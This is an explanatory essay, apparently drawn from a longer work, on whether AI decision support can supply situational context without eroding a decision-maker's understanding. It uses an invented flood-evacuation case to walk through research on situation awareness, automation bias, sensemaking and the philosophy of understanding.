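# Can AI decision support supply situational context without weakening human understanding?

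## What is situational understanding, and what does an AI system supply?

AI decision support is software that gathers, selects or interprets information for a person who still makes the decision. Commanders, physicians, pilots and emergency managers all use some form of it, from a warning light to a written briefing. It gives them supplied context, which is information about a situation that someone or something else has collected, ordered or interpreted. Personally built context is the picture a decision-maker forms by finding, selecting and connecting the facts herself. Hardly anyone relies on only one of these, since commanders have staffs and physicians have nurses. But AI systems shift a good deal of the searching and connecting from people to machines, and it is unclear how that affects the person who decides. A good briefing may give her more time to think about what the facts mean,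 but it may also remove the work through which she would have come to understand them.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined older versions of this question since at least the early 1980s, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. One invented case is enough to introduce the field's vocabulary.

A flood duty officer has to decide by evening whether to evacuate a low-lying district behind a river embankment. All day an AI system collects gauge readings, rain forecasts and road reports and writes her a briefing. At 14:00 the town gauge reads 3.2 metres, and the river is rising by 15 centimetres an hour. The embankment holds the river up to a reading of 5.0 metres, so at that rate the water will come over the top at 02:00. Two roads lead out of the district, and one of them, the riverside road, floods when the gauge reads 4.1 metres. Clearing the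 district takes five hours with both roads open and eight with only one.

### What the officer has to grasp

US Air Force crews back from Korea and Vietnam reportedly said that "situation awareness" decided who won a dogfight, and researchers adopted the term in the 1980s. Most of them now use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, from *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). It divides situation awareness into three ascending levels: perceiving what is in a situation, comprehending what it means for one's goals, and projecting how it will develop.

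The duty officer has perception once she knows that the gauge reads 3.2 metres and is climbing, that forecasters expect more rain upstream, and that both roads are open. She has comprehension once she connects these facts with each other and with her purpose, and sees that the water threatening the houses also threatens one of the two roads people would use to leave. She has projection once she works out that, at the present rate, the riverside road will flood at 20:00, six hours before the river tops the embankment.

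The connection moves her deadline from 21:00 to 18:45. She would get 21:00 by subtracting the five-hour clearance time from the 02:00 overtopping, but the riverside road floods at 20:00. If residents leave at a steady pace, the remaining road can carry three quarters of them between 20:00 and 02:00. The other quarter must leave before 20:00, which takes an hour and a quarter with both roads open.

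Endsley stresses that attention and working memory limit how much of this a person can do at once. Experience partly compensates for these limits. People who have done a job for years have mental models, or organised knowledge of how such situations tend to go, which let them recognise patterns that a newcomer has to work out. For example, an officer who has watched the riverside road flood twice can recognise the pattern without starting from gauge heights.

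Situation awareness is what a person knows about a situation at a given moment. She may reach it by recognising something familiar or through sensemaking, which is the work of fitting data to an explanation and revising the explanation when the data do not fit.

The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines situational understanding as "the product of applying analysis and judgment to relevant information" to determine how the variables of an operation and a mission relate to one another. The mission variables, which Army planners keep as a checklist, are the mission itself, the enemy, terrain and weather, the troops available, the time available, and the civilians in the area. The duty officer's equivalents would be the river, the roads, the residents, her crews and the hours left.

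The U.S. Army ranks understanding above data, information and knowledge. A single river gauge reading is data. Processing turns it into information, such as a plotted curve that shows the water rising 15 centimetres an hour. Analysis turns information into knowledge by working out what it means for the operation, such as that the riverside road will flood at 20:00. In the Army's account, only judgment turns knowledge into understanding, which it also describes as "knowing enough about the situation to change it by applying action".

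This overlaps heavily with comprehension in Endsley's sense, and some writers treat the two as the same thing. The Army's wording is still useful because it emphasizes using judgment to understand how the facts relate. The figure of 18:45 assumes that the river will keep rising at the same rate, that the care home can move its residents as fast as everyone else, and that people will leave even if last year's warning came to nothing. No gauge can confirm these assumptions, so the officer has to weigh them using what she knows of rivers, care homes and people. The U.S. Army holds that much of this knowledge is tacit, a feel for nuances and work-arounds that belongs to individuals and not to technology. That is doctrine, not an experimental result, and it dates from before software could write a fluent assessment of a flood.

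Situational understanding, in the sense that matters for AI support, is a grasp of how the facts fit together and what they imply for action. It covers comprehension and projection, and a person can have every fact in front of her without it. A machine could produce the figure of 18:45, and an officer who read it in a briefing would know something correct and important, but she might not understand the situation. Changing a fact is one way to test whether she does. Suppose that a blocked culvert puts the riverside road under water at 18:00. The whole job now depends on one road and needs eight hours, so to finish by 02:00 it must start by 18:00. An officer who understands how road and river combine will see at once that her deadline has moved, while one who knows only the figure will still be planning for 18:45.

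### What the machine does

"AI support" covers systems that do very different amounts of the officer's work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts them by the stage of work the machine takes over. A machine can acquire information, which includes sensing, collecting and filtering it. It can also analyse information by combining several sources into an assessment or a prediction, select an action, and carry the action out. Hospital examples of the four stages are, in order, a monitor that flags an abnormal reading, software that combines symptoms into a diagnosis, software that proposes a treatment, and a pump that delivers the drug.

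Information automation acquires and analyses information but leaves the choice of action to the person. Decision automation recommends or selects the action. Most of what vendors and armed forces call decision support is information automation with a little decision automation added. The flood officer might encounter any of the following.

| Output | In the flood case | Stage | What remains for the officer |
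| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | "Town gauge above 3 metres" | Acquisition | Finding out why, and what it threatens |
| Ranked feed | Forty reports in order of urgency | Acquisition, with analysis in the ranking | Reading and connecting them |
| Summary | A few lines on river, rain and roads | Analysis | Drawing the implications, noticing what is missing |
| Diagnosis | "The rise comes from a reservoir release upstream" | Analysis | Deciding what to do about it |
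| Recommendation | "Start the evacuation by 18:45" | Selection of an action | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Automatic warning | Messages go out to residents' phones | Carrying the action out | Watching, and stopping it in time |

A summary is not classed as acquisition here because it does more than pass the facts along in fewer words. Suppose forty reports have come in by 14:00 and the system reduces them to four lines. The river stands at 3.2 metres and is rising steadily. It should reach the top of the embankment at about 02:00. Both roads out of the district are open. Clearing the district takes five hours with both roads in use.

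Every line is accurate, and an officer who reads them will naturally settle on 21:00. But the system left out a report that gave the height at which the riverside road floods. To reduce forty reports to four lines, a system needs some estimate, explicit or not, of what the officer is deciding and which facts bear on it. By omitting the flooding height, it in effect treated the state of the roads as fixed. The choice of wording is also an interpretation. "Rising steadily" sounds calmer than "up 30 centimetres since noon", though both describe the same curve. If the system added a fifth line, "decision needed by 21:00", it would come close to selecting an action without recommending one.

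A human assistant who writes a four-line summary makes the same choices as a machine. The U.S. Army defines its common operational picture, the shared display that headquarters work from, as a display of relevant information tailored to the user's requirements, so someone has decided what is relevant before the commander looks at it. Cases differ in how much of the interpretation happens out of the decision-maker's sight and whether she can read the underlying reports.

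Within any one stage, a machine can also do more or less. When it helps to select an action, it might list several options, recommend one, or act unless the officer objects. Researchers combine stage and amount into a degree of automation, which is higher if the machine reaches a later stage of the work or performs a stage more fully. Degrees of automation can be ordered but not measured as quantities, and even the order is sometimes unclear. A system that writes a summary and recommends an evacuation clearly has a higher degree than one that only writes the summary. But there is no agreed way to rank a system that does all of the analysis and none of the selection against one that does little analysis and tentatively suggests an action.

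In a published exchange with Kaber, a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models like this four-stage scheme may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, because more than human information processing shapes how people and machines interact. They also wanted research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. The four stages are still a good way to describe what a system does, but learning how the officer will respond to it requires observation.

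Parasuraman and colleagues insisted that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and they judged a design mainly by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Two problems come up constantly in the research that followed. The first is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person takes over slowly or poorly after an automated system fails. Someone who has been monitoring has usually been less engaged than someone doing the work, people are bad at monitoring for long stretches, and the machine may have shown little of what it was doing. If the flood system crashes at 17:00, the officer has to take over a situation that she has been following at second hand.

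Automation bias is the use of an automated cue in place of one's own search and checking, so that the machine's errors and omissions carry over into the decision. It can occur even when the system has not crashed. It can lead to an error of omission, as when the officer doesn't consider the riverside road because the system raised no alarm about it. It can also lead to an error of commission, as when she sends buses down a road that the briefing lists as open, although the police have reported it closed and their report is on her desk.

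### How researchers measure understanding

A person's actions are a poor guide to her understanding. The officer may order the evacuation at 18:30 because she has worked out the problem with the road, because the system recommended it, or because her shift ends at 19:00. She may also understand everything and still choose badly. Critics of situation awareness have long complained that investigators reason in a circle when they infer from an operator's wrong response that she had lost awareness, and then use that loss to explain the response. To avoid this circularity, researchers need a measure of understanding that does not depend on the task's outcome.

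The most direct way to measure situational understanding is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator. The standard version is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. An experimenter might ask the flood officer what the gauge reads now (perception), why the riverside road matters (comprehension) and what the gauge will read at 20:00 (projection). Her score depends on whether her answers are correct, not on anyone's opinion of her. But the method tests what she has in her head with the screens off. An officer who has forgotten the gauge reading but could find it in two seconds scores badly, and that objection is more serious when the tool is an AI system she can ask again. The questions can also change what people pay attention to, since anyone asked about the riverside road will watch it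 afterwards. Some experimenters ask their questions while the work continues, which avoids the blackout but adds to the workload.

Self-ratings are far easier to collect, and they work outside the laboratory, but people can't report what they don't know they are missing. The officer with the accurate four-line briefing would probably rate her awareness as high, and she would be off by two and a quarter hours. A rating does capture confidence, which is worth having alongside an objective score because an officer who understands little will behave quite differently if she knows it.

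In another approach, the experimenters plant a false road report in the briefing and see whether the officer catches it. This is closer to what people fear from AI support, and it measures automation bias fairly directly, but it measures understanding less precisely. She may catch the error out of general suspicion, without understanding the flood at all. If she misses it, the experimenters can't tell from the result alone whether she never looked, looked and saw nothing odd, or noticed the conflict and trusted the machine over the police. They also can't repeat the test often, because participants grow wary.

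Lastly, experimenters can switch the system off halfway and have the person carry on by hand. Taking over after a failure matters in practice, and it is the natural test for the out-of-the-loop problem. However, performance depends on both how well the person understands the situation and how practised they are at working manually. An officer may know exactly what the situation is at 17:00 and still struggle because she hasn't pulled raw gauge data for a year.

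These measures do not always agree. Reviewers who pool studies sometimes count both answers to freeze questions and missed errors as "situation awareness", so it helps to check which measure a result about awareness is based on.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and reports a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. Of the seven antecedents it examined, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from a cockpit to a flood room. An earlier meta-analysis that compared measures of awareness reported a more favourable result, but it included only statistically significant positive correlations, on the ground that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance.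 Excluding the other correlations inflates the average and largely predetermines a positive result.

A moderate association is about what one would expect if awareness helps people act well without guaranteeing it. The association may not be causal, since experience could easily improve both awareness and decisions. AI support may weaken the association further. When a system recommends starting the evacuation at 18:30 and the officer complies, she has made a good decision, but her understanding may have contributed very little to it.

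### Action, understanding and later ability

Whether supplied context helps or harms the officer therefore involves three questions. The easiest to study is whether the briefing helps her make a better decision now, or the same decision sooner. The second is whether she understands the situation now. If the screens went dark at 17:30, could she explain why the riverside road sets the deadline, and work out what would follow if it flooded early? The third is whether, after two winters of briefings, she could build the picture herself on a night when the system is down.

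The answers can differ for the same officer and the same system. A reliable recommendation may improve her decisions while she understands less of each flood. A briefing that explains how road and river conditions combine may improve both her decision and her understanding that evening, but leave her out of practice at finding such connections in raw reports. Reading many good briefings may instead teach her what to look for. An experiment that lasts one afternoon and scores only decisions can show whether the system improves those decisions, but not how it affects an officer's understanding of the flood or her ability to find connections herself.

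## Why might decision-makers have to build context themselves?

Psychologists, writers on military command and philosophers have argued, for different reasons, that people who receive a finished picture of a situation miss something by not building it themselves. Some psychologists think that people remember and connect things better when they have worked them out, and that searching for facts tests an explanation in a way that reading it does not. Writers on command worry about what a staff leaves out of its reports. Several philosophers hold that one person cannot give another understanding by telling her things. These arguments don't depend on each other, and each would leave a different part of the work to the flood officer.

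### Remembering what one has produced

In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf asked whether people remember a word better when they come up with it than when they read it. They gave students at the University of Toronto cards with pairs of words. Some cards showed a complete pair, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others showed "rapid" and the letter f, and the student, knowing the words were synonyms, had to supply "fast". The rule and the letter left so little choice that students nearly always produced the intended word, so the experimenters could compare memory for the same words in both conditions. Every student said both words of each pair aloud, so supplying a word did not help merely because the student spoke it.

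In all five of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, with 12 or 24 students each, students remembered words they had generated better than words they had read. The advantage held when they picked the word out of a set of three, when they wrote down every word they could recall, and when they saw one word of a pair and had to give the other. It also held whether or not they knew a test was coming. Among the words they recognised correctly, students were more confident about the ones they had generated.

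The gain in the last experiment was modest. Students went through 66 rhyming pairs five times, with a test after each round. Those asked to recall the second word of each pair recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of the words they had read. The same students did both tasks, and Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that this design exaggerates the effect, partly because people attend more to the words they have to produce. But Slamecka and Graf had used separate groups of readers and generators in their first experiment, and the generators still did better.

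A seven-point difference on rhyming words is weak evidence about floods. The students' task also had little in common with an officer phoning round for gauge readings. They received the cue word, the rule and the first letter, and added one word they already knew. That resembles the officer using gauge readings already in her briefing to work out when the riverside road will flood.

The benefit may also be limited to what people produce themselves. In a recognition test with rhymes, students were better at recognising the words they had produced, but no better at recognising the cue words on the same cards. When Slamecka and Graf tested recall, the gap for cue words was only two points, 53% against 51%, though the experiment was too small to show that the benefit differed between the two kinds of word. If something similar happens in a flood room, an officer who calculates that the road will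 flood at 20:00 will remember the time, but may remember the readings behind it no better than if she had read them along with the answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether producing something helps people connect it with other things. Slamecka and Graf suggested that a student who has to find the second word of a pair must notice how the two words are related, while a student who reads both can ignore the relation. If so, producing information might help officers see how road and river combine. But connections across a whole list seem to suffer. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010), quoted in Matuschak's *Generation effect*, report that people who generate every word on a list often recall no more of it than people who read the list, and sometimes recall less. They attribute this to the extra attention given to each item, which they say disrupts memory for the order of the items. An officer has to hold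 the river, the roads, the residents and the remaining hours together, which is more like remembering a list than a pair, so working hard on each item might weaken her overview.

### How searching tests an explanation

The psychologist Gary Klein's research provides a stronger case for building one's own picture, although he did not set out to make that case. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fireground commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders rarely compared options. They recognised a fire as a kind they had met before, so they had expectations about what would happen next and knew an action that usually worked. They imagined carrying it out, and if they foresaw no trouble they went ahead. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. Researchers have since found the same pattern among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations.

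If experts decide this way, their decisions depend heavily on which cues reach them. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without being able to say why, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed into a basement fire nobody had known about. Someone writing him a four-line summary of the kitchen fire would probably have reported its location and size, but not that it was quiet.

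People don't always recognise what they are looking at. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) proposed data-frame theory for those cases in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*. A frame is an explanation that accounts for the data, such as a story about what caused an event or a map of where one is. People start with some frame, even a rough one, and use it to judge which facts matter and where to look for more. New facts may fit the frame, extend it or contradict it.

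*FOCUS*, a report for the U.S. Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), distinguishes six things people do with frames. They elaborate a frame by adding detail, question it when something doesn't fit, or preserve it by explaining away what doesn't fit. They also compare rival frames, look for a frame when none works, and replace one frame with another. Someone who replaces a frame may go back to data she had dismissed as irrelevant, because it matters under the new explanation.

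Suppose the flood officer thinks the river is rising because of rain in the hills. The gauges on the upstream tributaries should then be high, so she checks them. If one is flat, she has to consider another cause, such as a release from a reservoir. Her check tested her explanation because it could have shown that she was wrong. An officer who reads the same explanation in a briefing hasn't tested it. She doesn't know which gauges the system checked, or what reading would have counted against the explanation.

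The facts in the briefing may not help her find out. Whoever or whatever chose them had an explanation in mind, and facts chosen that way tend to support it. A briefing based on the rain explanation will probably include the rainfall figures and may well omit the flat gauge. She could question the explanation closely and still find nothing wrong with it, because the briefing leaves out the evidence against it.

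This is the theory's most important consequence for AI support, but it doesn't imply that people must gather facts themselves to test an explanation. The participants in the experiments by Sieck and colleagues gathered no facts themselves. Twelve Army specialists in information operations, six experts and six novices, read between 11 and 17 situation reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia, one at a time, and said what they thought was going on. The researchers had mixed in reports unrelated to the main events. Everyone looked for connections, but the experts found more. The experts were also more likely to question the quality of a report, while novices tended to take reports at face value and to dismiss important ones as noise.

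A later experiment used a written account of a bus that carried Serb students to college in Kosovo. After American forces withdrew the armoured escort in stages, the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10, because the students' mothers were keeping them at home. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped riding, and half asked who was really making the decision. Among people with field experience but less expertise, 23% asked each question, and among trained novices and lay people the figure never exceeded 10%. All of them had read the same account, so the difference came from what they already knew. Experts may have gained that knowledge through years of finding things out for themselves, but in the experiment they could question an account that someone else had supplied.

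Searching for information oneself is also a less reliable test than it sounds. Sieck and colleagues hold that people build a frame from one or two early facts and then let it guide their search, so they may look mainly where they expect to find support for it. Lost drivers, for example, will misread one landmark after another to fit the route they think they are on. In the bus experiment, participants became more confident after talking the problem through, though only three suggested that the families were responsible. An officer who builds her own mistaken picture of a situation can be more confident in it than one who was given the same picture.

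Sieck and colleagues conclude that analysis tools cannot "directly transmit understanding (frames)" to an analyst, because she always interprets their output with her own frames. They infer this from their model and did not test it by giving some participants a tool. If they are right, nobody receives a fully ready-made picture, and even the officer with the briefing does some sensemaking. She still has to do enough of it to notice a bad explanation.

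### Forecasters who look at the weather first

For decades, computer models have given weather forecasters a forecast before they write their own. Pliske, Crandall and Klein interviewed forecasters for their chapter *Competence in Weather Forecasting* (2004). The most skilled ones studied the observations and formed their own picture of the atmosphere before they read the computer guidance. Less skilled forecasters relied on the guidance from the start.

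Other accounts of the job are similar. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, quotes a 2003 study by Hahn, Rall and Klinger in which severe weather forecasters often began by looking out of the window at home. At work, an expert could look at a line of storms and predict which part of it would speed up, turn and do damage. Looking back at Pliske's work, LaDue (2013) noted that skill levels seemed to be best distinguished by how forecasters collected information and how they organised and explained it.

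Forecasters have a good reason to look at the observations first. If they derive their picture of the weather from the model, they can't use that picture to check the model, because any error in the model will be in both. A trainer on a forum run by EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency, made much the same distinction in an informal scale of forecasting skill. Forecasters in the middle of the scale rely heavily on computer models both to create their picture and to verify it, while those at the top readily find discrepancies in the models.

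However, these studies can't show that looking first makes anyone a better forecaster. Skilled forecasters may look first because their skill makes it worth their time, and a beginner who copied them might form a bad picture and trust it over a good model. Testing this would require assigning some forecasters to look first and others to see the model first, then scoring their forecasts. Designers have still built systems that ask for a person's own assessment before showing the machine's.

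The forecasters chose which observations to consult and in what order, and LaDue's summary suggests that this choice is part of the skill. But apart from the view out of the window, the observations came from satellites, radar and distant weather stations, so instruments and other people had done nearly all of the collecting.

### The commander's own means of looking

Commanders have always depended on supplied context, and the historian Martin van Creveld thought this put them in some danger. In *Command in War* (1985), he observes that information becomes more standardised and less specific as it passes up through a headquarters, so what reaches the top may include little detail about any particular place. A commander therefore needs what van Creveld calls a directed telescope, a way to examine any part of the battlefield he chooses without going through the regular reports. Napoleon used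 trusted officers for this. He sent them out with specific questions and compared their answers with what his staff had told him.

The flood officer could do the same with a telephone. Her briefing lists both roads as open. She rings the crew at the low point of the riverside road and asks how far the water is from the kerb. She learns only one fact, but she chose the question, and the answer hasn't passed through the system that wrote the briefing. If she asked the AI system instead, she would still choose the question, but the answer might come from the same faulty feed.

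Van Creveld's argument supports only limited information-gathering by commanders themselves. Napoleon decided where to check, but his officers rode out and looked, and he still relied on regular reports for most of what he knew. Van Creveld also describes how the practice can go wrong. In Vietnam, a company commander fighting on the ground might have several layers of superiors circling above him in helicopters, all watching the same firefight and tempted to direct it. Watching gave them plenty of context but drew them away from their own jobs. His evidence is historical, and nobody has counted the defeated commanders who also had good ways of checking events directly.

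Soldiers also often bring up coup d'oeil, an idea from Carl von Clausewitz's *On War*. The term literally means a stroke of the eye, and it refers to the ability to see quickly a truth that others would miss or would reach only after long study. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, published an essay about an imagined AI adviser that accompanies a battlegroup commander for years. Its author traces a commander's intuition to the study of theory, repeated practice, and lessons from successes and failures. A commander who relied on the adviser would practise less, and the author calls the resulting loss "cognitive debt". The essay also warns that such a commander might stay in the headquarters near the servers when he ought to be forward with his troops.

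That adviser doesn't exist, so no army has tested it. The worry is mostly about what happens to a commander over years, which gives little reason to think that he must assemble the current picture of the battlefield himself. Clausewitz thought most reports in war were uncertain and many were false, and he valued coup d'oeil partly because a commander has to act on them anyway. An officer who has it can presumably use it on a map that someone else has drawn. The essay even proposes that the adviser check the commander's work by watching for gaps in reconnaissance that he has missed.

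### Can one person tell another into understanding?

The philosophical argument would apply even if every briefing were complete and correct. It runs as follows.

1. To understand why something is so is to grasp how the facts behind it connect.
2. Grasping a connection is something a person does with her own abilities, and it takes more than believing that the connection exists.
3. Telling someone something gives her propositions to believe, and nothing more.
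4. So telling someone something cannot give her understanding.

Linda Zagzebski argues in *On Epistemology* (2009) that understanding something means grasping how its parts fit together, and that a person can't get this understanding from someone else the way she can get a fact. She thinks a good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which students come to understand.

Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire shows why believing an explanation might not be enough. A father tells his young son that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The son believes him and now knows why it burned down, but he doesn't seem to understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes what the boy lacks as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, draw the conclusion from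 the reasons, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons have changed. The flood officer needs the last of these abilities when a blocked culvert moves her deadline to 18:00. She might believe everything in a briefing about the original deadline and still be unable to work out the new one.

In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), Paulina Sliwa argues that to understand why something happened is to know why it happened, and that people can know this more or less fully. She therefore rejects the premise that grasping takes more than knowing. On this view, Pritchard's boy lacks understanding because he knows only one fact about the fire and none about current, heat or insulation. His father could tell him those facts too, and after enough of them the boy would understand. Likewise, a briefing that left the officer without understanding would have been too short.

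Sliwa's view fits the case of the boy well, but the flood is harder for it to explain. A briefing could cover what happens to the deadline if a blocked culvert floods the riverside road early, if the river is slower, or if a bus stalls. The list would never be complete, and the change that matters may be one nobody foresaw. An officer who understands the situation doesn't need the list, because she can work out the new case when it arises. Sliwa could reply that such an officer knows some general fact from which the cases follow. But the officer still has to apply that fact, and doing so looks very much like the ability Hills describes.

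Kenneth Boyd accepts that understanding requires a grasp, but he thinks that telling can sometimes provide one. In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), he argues that some understanding is easy, meaning that a listener with the right background grasps the connection just by taking in the words. If an officer who has watched the riverside road flood twice is told that it will flood at 20:00, she will immediately see how this affects her deadline, whereas a new colleague will learn only a fact about a road. If Boyd is right, the premise that telling gives people only propositions is false for some listeners, though they are often the ones who need the least help.

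In reply, Federica Malfatti mostly questions the inference rather than the premises. Even if a speaker can't transfer her understanding to a listener, she can give him what he needs to form his own. In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), Malfatti argues that this is possible even when the speaker doesn't understand the subject, provided that a theory or some other representation conveys the connections within it. For example, a pupil might understand a good explanation of tides read out by a substitute teacher who can't follow it herself. If Malfatti is right, the officer could come to understand the flood from a machine's explanation whether or not the machine understands anything.

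Zagzebski's remark about teachers already allows for much of this, so part of the dispute is about what counts as passing on understanding. That question doesn't matter to the officer, who needs to grasp how road and river combine before 18:45. All of these philosophers can accept that a well-chosen explanation might help her, but Zagzebski, Pritchard and Hills seem right that she would still have to do the grasping herself.

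### Which work has to be the officer's own

Together, the arguments make a good case that decision-makers must do some of the mental work themselves. They have to draw conclusions, ask what would count against the explanation they have been given, and see how the facts bear on one another. This work doesn't require them to gather the facts. An officer who receives all forty reports on paper and connects them herself satisfies every premise of the philosophical argument, even though she collected none of the readings.

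The best remaining reason for a decision-maker to gather some of the context herself is that a briefing may leave out a fact that would overturn it. This justifies her being able to look behind the briefing, and doing so when something seems off or a lot depends on one claim, but it falls well short of justifying collecting everything. Gathering might also help indirectly, if people who search make connections that they would not bother to make when reading. The arguments can't settle whether they do, but experiments that compare readers of AI summaries with people who searched the web address the question more directly.

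## Why might context be supplied by people or machines?

The flood officer has to read forty reports before she can connect them, and on a bad night there may be ten times as many. Nobody can read them all, so a person or a machine has to choose which ones she sees. This is the simplest argument for supplied context. Headquarters, hospitals and ships have also relied on briefings for generations. Some researchers go further and argue that no single person needs to hold the whole picture of a situation.

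### More reports than anyone can read

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 400 reports reach the officer in an hour, eight of them matter to her decision, and she can read 60. If she picks 60 at random, she will see an average of 1.2 of the eight (8 × 60/400). Each of the eight has an 85% chance of going unread, so the chance that she misses them all is about 27% (0.85⁸). If a filter instead passes on 60 reports, including 90% of the ones that matter, she reads all 60 and sees about seven of the eight.

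Real readers do better than random, since the officer would look at who had sent each report and skip the routine ones. If she could rule out half the pile at a glance without losing anything relevant, she could expect to find 2.4 of the eight relevant reports among the 60 she read. To match the filter, she would have to narrow the pile by eye to about 67 before she started reading.

However, she can't see what the filter dropped. If it has a 90% chance of keeping each relevant report, independently of the others, all eight get through only 43% of the time, and she can't tell from the 60 reports on her screen whether any are missing. If she had read 60 at random, she would at least know that she had seen only 15% of what came in. Spot checks don't help much. If the filter discarded one relevant report along with 339 others, reading 20 of the 340 gives her about a 6% chance of finding it.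 The loss may not matter if the other seven reports contain the same information, but a filter that drops the same kind of report every time can do more harm than one that errs at random.

A filter could also leave her more time to think. Adams and Pew argue in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that a pilot has to keep constructing his situational awareness, and that this takes mental resources away from whatever else he is doing. If they are right, an officer who spends the hour searching through reports has less capacity left to work out how the river will affect the road. The filter might therefore help her do the work that Zagzebski and Hills think nobody can do for her. But she might instead spend the extra time answering more telephone calls. The arithmetic shows only that she will see more of the relevant facts.

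### What a human briefer can do

People in organisations supplied context to decision-makers long before computers did. Army staffs condense reports for a commander, intelligence analysts brief ministers, and doctors going off shift hand their patients over to doctors coming on. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) describes how this works on a Royal Navy Type 23 frigate, based on observations in a simulator ashore. Crew members called picture compilers and picture supervisors identify and classify new targets. Two warfare officers then rely on the picture these crew members have made to judge which targets threaten the ship and assign weapons to them.

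This precedent shows that people can act on context supplied by others, even when a mistake could sink the ship. It is weaker evidence that they understand the situation, and some of their understanding may depend on knowing the compilers' job. Human briefers also do things for their listeners that a machine may not.

People can question a briefer. On the frigate, crew members pointed at the screens when something needed clarifying. The flood officer can ask a colleague why he thinks the road is open and what he left out. AI systems built on language models can now do much of this. They answer follow-up questions in plain language and can retrieve the report behind a claim, but they are less reliable when she asks why they omitted something. A model writes its explanation after the selection is made, and the explanation may not match how the selection was actually made. If a separate program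 ranked the reports, the model may have no access to the reasons at all. People misremember their reasons too, so in either case the officer would do better to check the discarded reports than to rely on the explanation.

A good briefer also knows what his listener knows. He can give an experienced officer only the time the road will flood, and explain to a newcomer how that affects the deadline. An AI system can keep a record of the officer's role, her earlier questions and every briefing it has sent her, which may well be better than a colleague's memory. But the record shows only what she received, not whether she noticed or understood it. A colleague across the desk can see that she was on the telephone when the 16:00 update arrived, or that she looks puzzled, while a system would have to ask her something to find out.

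Finally, a briefer answers for his errors. If he tells the officer that the road is open and it isn't, he has to face her the next morning, which gives him a reason to admit that he hasn't confirmed it. An AI system has no job to lose, though its developers can train it to express doubt and measure how often its confident statements are true, and a court might hold them or the agency liable. Even so, the officer isn't hearing from someone whose reputation depends on being right about the road. But fear of blame may also lead a briefer to soften bad news, or to pass on all 400 reports so that nobody can accuse him of leaving one out.

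A machine can process far more reports than a person can in the same time. At the officer's reading speed, seven people would have to read for an hour to finish 400 reports, and someone would then have to combine what they had read. Each retelling loses detail, as van Creveld observed of military headquarters. A machine can process all 400 together, so it might connect a gauge reading in one report with a remark about a road in another.

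### Displays that show how the facts connect

Ecological interface design shows the officer how facts relate to each other and leaves her to draw the conclusions, whereas a briefing usually gives her facts or conclusions drawn from them. The engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s for complex industrial plants, where the worst trouble often comes from events nobody planned for. The word "ecological" comes from a school of psychology that studies how people perceive their surroundings.

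Designers of ecological displays start with the constraints of the system, which are the physical laws, capacities and purposes that hold whatever happens. In a cooling circuit, for example, the water flowing into a sealed section must equal the water flowing out. A conventional panel shows the two flows as separate readings, so the operator has to compare them in her head. An ecological display draws both flows as a single shape, which changes if they don't balance. If a pipe leaks in a way no designer foresaw, there may be no alarm for it, but the operator can still see that the flows no longer balance.

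A version for the flood might plot the river's expected height over time, with lines marking the heights that would flood the riverside road and top the embankment. A second plot below it would show how many residents could leave in each hour. The officer could slide the start of the evacuation along the time axis and see how many people would still be in the district at 02:00. Starting at 18:45 would leave no one there, and starting at 19:30 would leave 15% of the residents. If she moved the road's closing time to 18:00 to allow for the blocked culvert, she would see at once that 18:45 was too late. The display recommends nothing, but it shows the connection that the four-line summary left out.

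This context is still supplied, because a designer decided months earlier that the river, the road and the rate of evacuation belonged on one screen. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, in *Designing for Situation Awareness*, complain that researchers mostly ask what an operator is aware of, and seldom what she ought to be aware of. Ecological design tries to settle that question beforehand. But if the designer forgot that the care home needs longer to move its residents, the screen would clearly show the officer the wrong deadline.

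*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of such displays with licensed operators in a realistic simulation of a boiling water reactor. The six crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one. After a day of training and a refresher, each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern one operator in each crew. These operators used three sets of displays: computer versions of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with some added graphics, and the ecological displays. The plant's written procedures covered the fault in half the scenarios, and in the other half the operators had to work out the problem for themselves. Each scenario began with five to ten minutes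 of monitoring, after which the alarms started and the operators spent another 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the fault.

Burns and colleagues (2008) found that the operators had better situation awareness with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones when no procedure covered the fault, but not when one did. Lau and colleagues found a similar pattern in the operators' performance, which an expert scored against solutions agreed in advance. The ecological displays helped in the monitoring phase of the scenarios without procedures and made little difference elsewhere. This combined effect of display, scenario and phase accounted for 12% of the variation in performance, after an adjustment for workload. The researchers had also expected the displays to help operators solve unfamiliar problems once the alarms had started, but they did not find that benefit.

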